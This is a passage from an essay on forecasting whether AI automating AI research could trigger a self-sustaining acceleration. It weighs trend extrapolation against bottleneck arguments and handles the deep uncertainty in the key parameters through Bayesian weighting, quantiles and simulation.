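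Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they use the 9% as a generous estimate. Reaching the threshold over 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. If AI sped up progress 1.8-fold over the same 16 points, the gain was a little under 4% per point. With a λ of 0.5 to account for duplicated effort, research effort must have grown about 3.2-fold, or roughly 8% per point, to produce that speed-up. AI could therefore have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

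### What would move either figure

The threshold depends heavily on the return to research. One estimate puts the efficiency gain for the whole training process at tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, that gain implies a return of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. This is below the estimated 9%, which would imply that the acceleration was already self-sustaining.

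Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. The calibration leaves out the recent growth in AI labour, such as OpenAI's hundredfold increase. If total effort had grown fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23%. It would also rise if better algorithms added less to a model's score than the same multiple of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' findings on scale cast doubt on whether the two are interchangeable. If the gain from algorithms were half as large, the threshold would double to about 31%.

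The estimate of 9% per point is probably too high as an average over the period, because the self-reported gain applies to people's own tasks, not to research as a whole. If labour is given a weight of one third, the estimate falls to about 3% per point. The estimate also combines figures for two different models, since staff reported the fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap is to Opus 4.8.

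But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the gain per point over those nine would have been at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic fit the same pattern. They were flat until 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code, and climbed faster in 2026 when it could work alone for longer.

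A second method of estimating the middle factor suggests why it might keep rising. It multiplies two numbers:

research gain per ECI point = γ × share of research spending on AI labour

Here γ is how much one more ECI point is worth compared with running more copies of a model. Research from 2023 implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI labour. If a tenth of research spending went on AI labour, the gain per point would be at most 3%. To reach the threshold, AI labour would have to take up more than about half of research spending with the higher γ, and almost all of it with the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on its actual share. They think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, but OpenAI's figures suggest it is growing very fast.

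The estimates of γ come from two separate studies with different tasks and old models, so this method is no more reliable than the first. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the whole calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain part is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues still cite the paper to support their view that gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. That direction is plausible, but a single average can't show how fast the gain per point is rising, so it can't be used to predict when gains will cross the threshold.

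### Better at optimising, or better at everything?

Crossing the threshold would not necessarily make AI improve faster at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, more efficient algorithms must keep improving them. Suppose one tripling of efficiency added 7 points to a measure of broad capabilities, the next added 3 and the third added 1. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while broad capabilities barely changed.

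Current models already show this kind of gap within AI research. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up was 2.9-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5-fold with Opus 4.5 that November, 30-fold with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that real training runs don't speed up by as much.

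AI does worse on more open-ended tasks. PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can further train a small open model to score better on other benchmarks. Clark reports that the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while the versions produced by human researchers scored 51%. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues.

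Results on research judgement are mixed. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and had models suggest the next step. A Claude model that knew how each session had ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

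In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

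Clark and Anthropic argue that weak judgement may not hold AI research back much. Breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that work. This is a strong argument that AI can keep improving today's methods, but a weaker one that it can keep progress accelerating once those improvements become harder to find. Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that tries to raise its benchmark scores and, in doing so, discovers an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples as they work.

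### Growth spurts

AI may speed up only part of model training, which could cause a temporary growth spurt. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that both use compute. Overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process uses half the compute at first, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9% more. Improving the second process can at most double the original efficiency, so the spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the first.

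A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit, although some algorithms have already improved by several factors of ten and may still improve a lot. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. The research gain per ECI point could rise above 15% during a growth spurt and later fall back. A forecaster who saw it pass 15% would still need to know which parts of training AI was improving and how much more those parts could improve.

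## How should trends and bottleneck arguments be weighed against each other?

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can agree with those who expect a bottleneck about every measurement so far, but they disagree about whether those measurements will still be a good guide once AI does more of the research. Trend forecasters argue that the trend already includes the effect of past shortages. Bottleneck forecasters reply that the next shortage will be different, and each argument is right under some conditions.

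### Does a trend already contain its bottlenecks?

It does, as long as the inputs to research keep growing in their past proportions. The table shows why, using the production function that Whitfill and Wu used to combine labour and compute. It gives the factor by which research effort grows in a year if the two inputs start equal and have equal weight.

| Growth in labour | Growth in compute | Research effort if σ is 0.5 | Research effort if σ is 2 |
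|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Twofold | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tenfold | Twofold | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 1,000-fold | Twofold | 4.0 | 273 |
| Twofold | None | 1.3 | 1.5 |

When labour and compute both double, the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, doesn't affect the result. A forecaster who has only seen years like that can't learn σ from them, but doesn't need it to predict another such year. If labour grows a thousandfold while compute only doubles, the result depends heavily on σ, and the past trend contains almost no information about it.

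If compute keeps doubling, extra AI labour can only add to research effort, even when σ is low. A compute bottleneck then limits how far progress can rise above the trend, but gives no reason to expect progress below it. Progress falls below the trend if compute growth slows and labour doesn't make up for it. "There will be no explosion" and "progress will slow" therefore need different evidence, though people often treat them as one prediction.

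A smooth trend can also hide a worsening shortage. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of Moore's law. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, even though the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, because companies spent vastly more money and employed more people. A forecaster in 1990 could safely have extended the trend, but only by assuming that research budgets would keep growing.

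The proportions of inputs to AI research have started to change. The share of OpenAI's research compute devoted to coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months, and no company's staff or stock of chips has grown nearly as fast. AI labour may still be a small part of the total, so the old trend could hold for some time. But each further such increase weakens the claim that the trend already accounts for the bottleneck.

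### What a bottleneck argument has to specify

Someone who predicts a bottleneck should name the scarce input, estimate how easily other inputs can replace it, say when the shortage will start to limit progress, and explain why progress has not slowed already. The table applies these requirements to four possible bottlenecks.

| Scarce input | Can anything replace it? | When would it limit progress? | Why has progress not slowed yet? |
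|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | Partly, data that models generate and programs check | After about 2028 | The supply has grown fast enough |
| Compute for experiments | Disputed, since estimates of σ run from about 0 to 2.6 | When AI labour grows much faster than the stock of chips | Staff and chips have grown together |
| Research judgement | Perhaps a larger number of experiments | When AI does nearly all the other work | People still supply it |
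| Coordination between AI researchers | Partly, better tools for dividing the work | When the workforce grows faster than it ever has | Research has usually been short of researchers |

The argument about text includes a date, so observers can check it, but developers have already found a partial substitute for text. The argument about experiment compute meets every requirement except the second, which determines whether the limit is severe or mild.

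Shortages of compute, judgement and coordination would appear only after AI labour had multiplied, which is a reasonable explanation for the lack of a slowdown so far. But this explanation also means that steady progress, the most obvious evidence against the prediction, doesn't count against it yet, so anyone who relies on it should name another observation that would change their mind. For compute, that observation could come from the randomised test of research budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed. If researchers with much less compute discovered nearly as much, the result would seriously weaken the bottleneck argument without relying on the lack of a slowdown.

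Bottleneck arguments often fail to say how large a speed-up the bottleneck would still allow. Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but his example, which uses Amdahl's law, still allows a tenfold speed-up. His argument is a good one against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, because such growth would eventually reach any fixed limit. But it doesn't count against a forecast of three years of progress in four months, which requires only a ninefold speed-up, unless someone shows that the limit is below ninefold.

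### Splitting a trend into its drivers

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by working out which inputs produced a trend and then forecasting each one separately. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for METR's time horizon.

They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). Algorithms improve as in Jones's model, but with experiment compute as the input in place of labour. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, it follows that:

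growth rate of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r, the returns to research, is the effect of the better algorithms that come from more experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so e must have stayed roughly constant. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

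To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and the slopes were similar across families and benchmarks. Because the line flattened slightly at the top and the evidence covers only two families, the researchers call it consistent with their theory but not decisive.

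They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The formula then predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after it. Suppose doublings take seven months before the slowdown and 14 months after it. A milestone three doublings past the slowdown then arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings past it arrives 42 months late. If the flattening at the top of the trend line is real, the delays are longer still. In a version of the calculation that allows for it, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

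The calendar dates are outdated because they assume the seven-month doubling time. At METR's 131-day doubling time, AI would reach a time horizon of one work-month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. The slowdown would instead delay longer horizons, such as ten work-years, which AI would otherwise reach in late 2029 on the same trend.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, a continuous growth rate of 1.27. Tadepalli compares this with growth in training compute of 4.5-fold a year, a rate of 1.50, and attributes 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 46%, of the growth in time horizons to software. Uncertainty in the software estimate alone means the share could be from 31% to 71%. Two other methods he cites give 40% and 52%.

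How much a compute slowdown would matter depends partly on where the software progress came from, which the 46% share doesn't show. The table starts from METR's doubling time of 131 days and compares two extreme assumptions.

| Growth of compute | Doubling time if software progress does not depend on compute | Doubling time if compute drives all software progress |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 131 days | 131 days |
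| Half as fast | 179 days | 262 days |
| None | 285 days | Growth fades away |

Splitting a trend therefore lets the forecaster put numbers on the bottleneck question. A software intelligence explosion would start with much more AI labour but no growth in compute. Even if that labour can speed up software progress without more compute, progress must become about 2.2 times as fast just to keep the horizon growing at its present rate, and about 22 times as fast to make the horizon grow ten times as fast.

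Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption, because no amount of labour, human or artificial, can speed up algorithmic progress in their main model. They acknowledge that the model stops applying if a software-only explosion begins. In an extension that adds human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, but that calculation assumes that staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. The delays they project are therefore evidence about what happens if compute slows and no explosion occurs, but not about whether a compute shortage would prevent one.

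### Four hypotheses and one measurement

Bayes' rule shows how far new data can settle the disagreement. A forecaster gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose the forecaster considers four hypotheses about how fast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising, and then measures a rise of 16 points a year with a standard error of 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood is proportional to:

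exp(−(observed − predicted)² / (2 × 3²))

The rates and priors in the table are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Predicted points per year | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend, before and after automation | 15 | 30% | 0.95 | 42% |
| Acceleration already under way | 20 | 20% | 0.41 | 12% |
| Bottleneck already limiting progress | 10 | 20% | 0.14 | 4% |
| Bottleneck that appears only after automation | 15 | 30% | 0.95 | 42% |

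The measurement is informative about the present, cutting the probability of an existing bottleneck from 20% to 4% and that of an existing acceleration from 20% to 12%. But the steady trend and the late bottleneck predict the same score, so the measurement raises their probabilities by the same factor. Even a more precise measurement would not separate them. With a standard error of 1 instead of 3, the probabilities of the other two hypotheses would fall almost to zero, and the steady trend and the late bottleneck would each have a probability of about 50%.

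To distinguish the steady trend from the late bottleneck, a forecaster needs an observation that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an experiment on compute budgets produced a result three times as likely under either bottleneck hypothesis as under the steady trend. Starting from the posteriors in the table, that result would raise the late bottleneck to about 66% and lower the steady trend to about 22%. One such experiment could therefore improve a long-range forecast more than several more years of benchmark scores.

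The table also leaves out a possibility that fits 16 points a year just as well, namely a feedback loop that already reinforces itself but is too weak to notice. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

R = research gain × share passed on / added difficulty

Suppose a 1% improvement in AI's research ability could make later research 0.8% more productive, but only half of that gain reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. If the improvement also makes further progress 0.3% harder, R is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.3. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold.

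An R slightly above 1 can take years to show up in the data. With an R of 1.2, each cycle amplifies an improvement by at most 20%. If a cycle takes six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double, no matter how much effort the company puts into research. Fast progress is poor evidence that R has passed 1, because more money and chips can speed up research without changing R.

Burtsev illustrates both points with simulations in which AGI would take 24 years without any feedback. In one, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings AGI forward by almost three years. In another, R rises modestly above 1 for a time and falls back well before AGI, which arrives after about 13 years. Burtsev chose the main parameters to produce different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet constrain them, so the simulations are not forecasts.

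In the same model, companies that pass improvements to one another can form a self-reinforcing system even if none of them is self-reinforcing alone. For example, if an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements 0.8 times its size at that company and 0.3 times its size at the other, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for self-reinforcement. A study of a single company, such as METR's at Anthropic, could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on exchange between companies. Burtsev recommends measuring the parts of the loop directly, including how much AI raises research productivity, how much of the gain reaches the next system, and how long a cycle takes.

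### The case for trends and the case for looking past them

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue for quantitative trend extrapolation because they judge that it has a better record than intuition alone, and because they see the past ten years of AI as a series of supposed limits that developers overcame. They also think that early forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain have held up well. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used this approach to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. The approach is less precise than those two forecasts suggest, since the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict 2010 and in 1999 to predict 2040.

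In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level and badly for tasks it can't do at all. A task with near-zero scores has no trend to extend, so people tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of today's. An influential 2013 economics paper predicted that computers would be good at tasks programmers could spell out as rules, shortly before deep learning made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil concludes that anchoring on current abilities leads people to underestimate progress.

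His criticism applies to some bottleneck arguments too. Anyone who says that research judgement will hold AI back because today's models lack it is also projecting current abilities into the future. They need to explain why judgement is hard to learn, for example because quick, checkable feedback is scarce.

For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30, and developers already train leading models with that much compute. In his view, they still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that the total compute needed to find one lies between the amount used so far, which he puts at no more than 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. If the total used grows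 a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but then argues that the true chance is significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

This argument shows, without relying on any benchmark, that human-level AI by 2030 is possible. But the 20% assumes that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which nobody can test. It also depends on a trend in compute, so even when reasoning from first principles, we still have to ask whether the inputs will keep growing. If the total grew only tenfold, the same reasoning would give about 7%.

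### Who has to prove what?

The philosophical case for scepticism concerns what happens after AI reaches human level. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to that level. He rejects the further claim that its intelligence will then accelerate until it exceeds ours by about as much as ours exceeds that of mice. He cites, as a strong version of this claim, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such a claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not provided it.

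He uses "extraordinary" to mean that the claim has a low prior probability, so Bayes' rule can express the burden of proof as a number. To reach 50%, someone who starts at 2% needs evidence that is 49 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, while someone who starts at 20% needs a ratio of only four. Two people can therefore read the same studies of r, agree on their quality, and still disagree about whether an explosion is probable.

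Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis, which compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to modern estimates of r, because they all come from the progress seen so far.

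Defenders of the hypothesis can reply by defending a weaker version of it. *rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it, and faces weaker objections. The definition used here, years of progress in months or less, is also weaker than the version Thorstad criticizes. AI researchers have already made three years' worth of progress many times, so doing it in four months would be unprecedented only in speed. Ideas getting harder to find doesn't rule this out either, because Jones's model includes that effect and still produces acceleration when r is above 1.

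Another of Thorstad's arguments has lost force. He observed that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings, and challenged his opponents to name a performance measure that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, has grown that way. Chess ratings are also logarithmic, with every extra 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Whether a curve looks linear or exponential depends on the units, so its shape matters less for forecasting an explosion than how much each gain helps with further research.

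Thorstad's burden of proof is therefore heavy for predictions of infinite or thousandfold growth in intelligence, and lighter for predictions of a few years' progress in a few months. In the near term, it also applies to his own side. AI has improved steadily for years, so someone who expects progress to stop before AI can automate coding is the one predicting a departure from experience.

### How the weights should change

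A trend deserves weight for a given date in proportion to the chance that the conditions behind it will still hold then. If p is that chance, the probability that a milestone arrives by the date is:

p × (probability from the trend) + (1 − p) × (probability from the drivers)

The drivers are the separate forecasts of compute, labour and software, along with any bottleneck that meets the four requirements. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that the inputs will get far enough out of proportion to break the trend. Then p, the probability that the trend still holds, is 85% after one year, 61% after three years and 20% after ten. If extrapolating the trend gives a 70% chance of month-long tasks within three years and forecasting from the drivers gives 40%, the combined forecast is 0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 40%, or about 58%.

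In practice, the 15% should rise when AI labour grows much faster than chips, or when companies plan to slow their spending, as OpenAI did in its projections for the years after 2028. When no bottleneck argument is specific enough to use, the remaining weight should be spread over a wide range of outcomes, because the failure of a trend doesn't by itself make any particular bottleneck more likely.

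The weights also depend on which part of the forecast is at issue.

| Question | Weight on past trends | Weight on drivers and bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| When can AI do all the work of AI research? | High for the next few years, on tasks AI can already partly do | Higher for later dates and for abilities that AI still lacks |
| How much faster does research then go? | Low, since measured uplift is only a starting point | High, especially for how well labour can replace experiments |
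| Does the speed-up feed a further speed-up? | Very low, because the inputs no longer grow in proportion | High, but estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 |
| How far does the acceleration run? | Almost none | High for physical limits and cycle times, with very wide errors |

A forecaster can thus extend the time-horizon trend to 2028 with some confidence and still regard an explosion as an open question.

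Trends would regain some weight once AI was doing the research, because forecasters could then measure a new trend under those conditions. But they might have little time to use it. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first three doublings of software quality take about ten and a half months, and progress reaches ten times its initial pace only six and a half months after that.

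## What should a forecaster do when the key numbers are so uncertain?

A forecast built from the drivers of AI progress depends on numbers that researchers know only roughly. In Jones's model of research, the date of an explosion depends mainly on the difference between λ, which sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β, which sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A small error in estimating this difference can move the forecast date by decades.

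### From 19 months to never

In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, e is 0.39, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. Adding up all the doublings gives the time at which the formula reaches infinity:

limit = 4.5 months / (1 − 2^(−e))

Progress becomes ten times as fast once 90% of that time has passed. The table shows both times, measured from full automation, and how much software would have to improve for progress to speed up tenfold.

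| e | r, if λ is 1.40 | Progress ten times as fast | Limit | Improvement needed for the tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 17 months | 19 months | About 370-fold |
| 0.10 | 1.08 | 5 years | 5.6 years | 10¹⁰-fold |
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 25 years | 27 years | 10⁵⁰-fold |
| 0 or below | 1 or below | Never | Never | None is enough |

When e is small, halving it roughly doubles the wait. Lowering e by 0.1 delays the limit by about six months if e starts at 0.39, but by more than 22 years if it starts at 0.12. Nobody can measure the returns to research, r, precisely enough to tell 1.08 from 1.01. For reinforcement learning alone, the published estimate of r has a 90% range of 0.38 to 2.71.

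The last column shows that a barely positive e has nearly the same effect as an e of zero. A tenfold speed-up requires software to improve by 1/e factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before reaching its limits. To reach a tenfold speed-up within those limits, e would have to be at least about 0.06 if 16 factors of ten remain, or 0.17 if only 6 do.

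### Why no average date exists

Suppose a forecaster considers every value of e between −0.2 and 0.4 equally likely. In a third of cases, e is below zero and the formula never reaches infinity. The average time to reach it is therefore infinite, and would be even if the chance of never reaching it were much smaller.

Leaving those cases out doesn't help. The average wait is about five years for values of e between 0.01 and 0.4, about eight years if the range starts at 0.001, and about 11 if it starts at 0.0001. The average grows without limit as the starting value approaches zero. A computer simulation would still produce an average, but it would depend on how close to zero the smallest positive draw happened to fall.

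Quantiles avoid this problem. In the same example, the chance of reaching the limit is 10% within 21 months, 25% within 28 months, 50% within 5.6 years and 60% within 14 years, and the chance of never reaching it is 33%. A forecaster who left out the cases that never reach the limit would report a median of 2.9 years, about half the true median.

A useful forecast therefore gives the probability of "never" along with several quantiles of the whole distribution. If "never" has a probability above 50%, the median is also "never", but the forecaster can still say when the chance reaches 10% or 25%. Replacing "never" with "not before 2100", or another fixed date, makes the forecast possible to check. The waiting times above start at full automation, so a calendar forecast has to add the uncertain time until then.

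### 200,000 draws

Tadepalli uses simulation to handle the uncertainty. In his model of research tasks, an explosion requires efficiency returns and capability returns to both exceed 1, and six inputs determine these two ratios. Each of the simulation's 200,000 runs draws a random value for each input, calculates both ratios and records whether an explosion would follow. The table lists the inputs and the share of the uncertainty that each explains by itself. Growth rates are continuous rates per year.

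| Input | Central value | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
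| Growth in the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | About 0% |

Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it "is not the probability" of a software intelligence explosion, and he thinks such noisy data cannot support a precise probability.

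A result near 50% would also be hard to avoid, because the central estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07, so close to the threshold of 1 that roughly half the draws fall on each side however wide the range is. The returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws, and by a rough calculation, doubling the spread of the efficiency rate would lower that share only to about 53%.

The choice of range strongly affects the capability returns. They are 3.45 when every input is at its central value, but the median across draws is 2.01. The median is lower because the central values of k and σ both lie towards the top of their ranges, where they favour an explosion, and most draws fall below them.

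To find out which input matters most, Tadepalli uses a variance analysis. Each draw counts as 1 if it leads to an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of such a result is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of explosions, so here it is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. The analysis then works out how much variance would remain, on average, if researchers knew one input exactly:

share explained = 1 − (average remaining variance / total variance)

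None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, so knowing that growth was this slow would remove all the uncertainty. Of the fastest fifth, 85% did, which leaves a variance of about 0.13. Over the whole range, learning the efficiency growth rate would remove 45% of the variance, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of inputs. For example, middling efficiency growth leads to an explosion only if research staff grew slowly.

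Growth in the time horizon explains almost none of the uncertainty, although the doubling time has a large effect on forecasts of when AI will automate research. One reason is that the capability condition usually holds anyway. Another is that the range assumed for growth is narrow, corresponding to doubling times of 107 to 161 days and excluding METR's long-run figure of 196 days. An input's share of the uncertainty depends partly on how wide a range the researcher gave it, so these shares also depend on judgement.

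### How fast is AI becoming more efficient?

Published estimates of the most important input differ widely. The table converts six of them into efficiency returns by dividing each continuous rate by Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 for staff growth. Tadepalli averages the first four, and Cunningham and colleagues list the last two.

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
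| Running open models, at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Initial training of language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Initial training, counting only gains that help at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| The whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.46 |
| The whole training process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.68 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. For a software intelligence explosion, the cost of running a model matters most. But the 3.2-fold estimate comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and its 90% range is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The training estimates cover longer periods but measure the cost of training a model rather than running it. The estimates for the whole process also count improvements made after initial training, and they lack reliable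 figures on the computing power used to train models since 2024.

The 1.1-fold estimate leaves out every gain that depends on larger computers. It would be right if the stock of chips stopped growing and researchers could not find algorithms suited to a fixed stock. To choose between 1.1-fold and 3-fold, a forecaster therefore has to judge how much the compute bottleneck would limit progress.

Prices suggest much faster progress. Tadepalli cites a finding that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Part of that fall comes from better hardware, which accounts for about 1.3-fold a year, and from changes in what companies charge. Another part comes from extra training, such as training a small model to imitate a large one. Cutting the cost of running a model tenfold this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training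 compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep doing this, so price trends are a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli sets the spread around his weighted average by averaging the sources' own margins of error, so disagreement between the sources does not widen it. The resulting range, gains of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, excludes the tenfold estimate and even the 1.1-fold estimate that went into the average.

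### What the simulation cannot vary

The simulation draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data, but some of them are probably connected. Companies that hire faster should also improve their algorithms faster, so efficiency and staff probably grow quickly or slowly together. The ratio between them would then vary less than it does in the simulation.

Any link between the two conditions for an explosion matters less. If the efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%, then both hold in 41% to 56% of draws, however the two are linked.

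The ranges are a bigger problem. Adding experiment compute to Tadepalli's measure of research effort raises its growth rate from 0.86 to 1.15, which lowers the central efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Measuring effort by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, who increase by only about 23% a year, would raise the returns to 4.4. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the top of his range for effort growth, but he set the bottom, 0.64, to be as far below 0.86 as 1.15 is above it on a logarithmic scale, rather than estimating it separately.

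More draws can't reveal an error in the equations, because every draw uses them. Tadepalli's model, for example, includes neither a shortage of compute for experiments nor AI with superhuman research taste. If there is a 30% chance that the compute shortage would prevent any explosion, the model's 49% probability of an explosion falls to 34%. If superhuman taste would also cause an explosion in a fifth of the cases where the model predicts none and compute is plentiful, the probability rises to 41%. Both adjustments are guesses, but leaving them out means assuming that both are zero.

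### Averaging, splitting and widening

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single model can average several. Since a model's forecast can be "never", which can't be averaged with dates, the forecaster has to average the models' probabilities of an explosion by each date. Suppose three models give an 80%, 50% and 5% chance of an explosion within five years of full automation. With equal weights, the average is 45%. If an experiment then ruled out the third model, the average would rise to 65%.

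The average protects against relying on one badly wrong model, but it can make a forecast look more broadly supported than it is. Models of AI progress often share data. Several estimates of r use the same history of computer vision, and both Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project rely on METR's time horizons. A fourth model that used the same data would add little independent evidence. The forecaster also has to choose the weights by judgement, because nobody has been able to test any of the models on an intelligence explosion. A forecaster should therefore publish the separate results next to the average, so that readers can see that the 45% combines estimates as far apart as 80% and 5%.

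A forecaster can also estimate the probability of each step separately, assuming the earlier steps happen. Suppose there is a 60% chance of full automation by 2035. If that happens, there is a 70% chance that research becomes several times faster. If research does speed up, there is a 50% chance that the speed-up sustains itself, and if it does, a 60% chance that it lasts long enough to produce years of progress in months. Multiplying these gives about a 13% chance that all four happen. Splitting the forecast lets specialists judge the step they know best, and it stops people from treating evidence about automation as evidence about acceleration.

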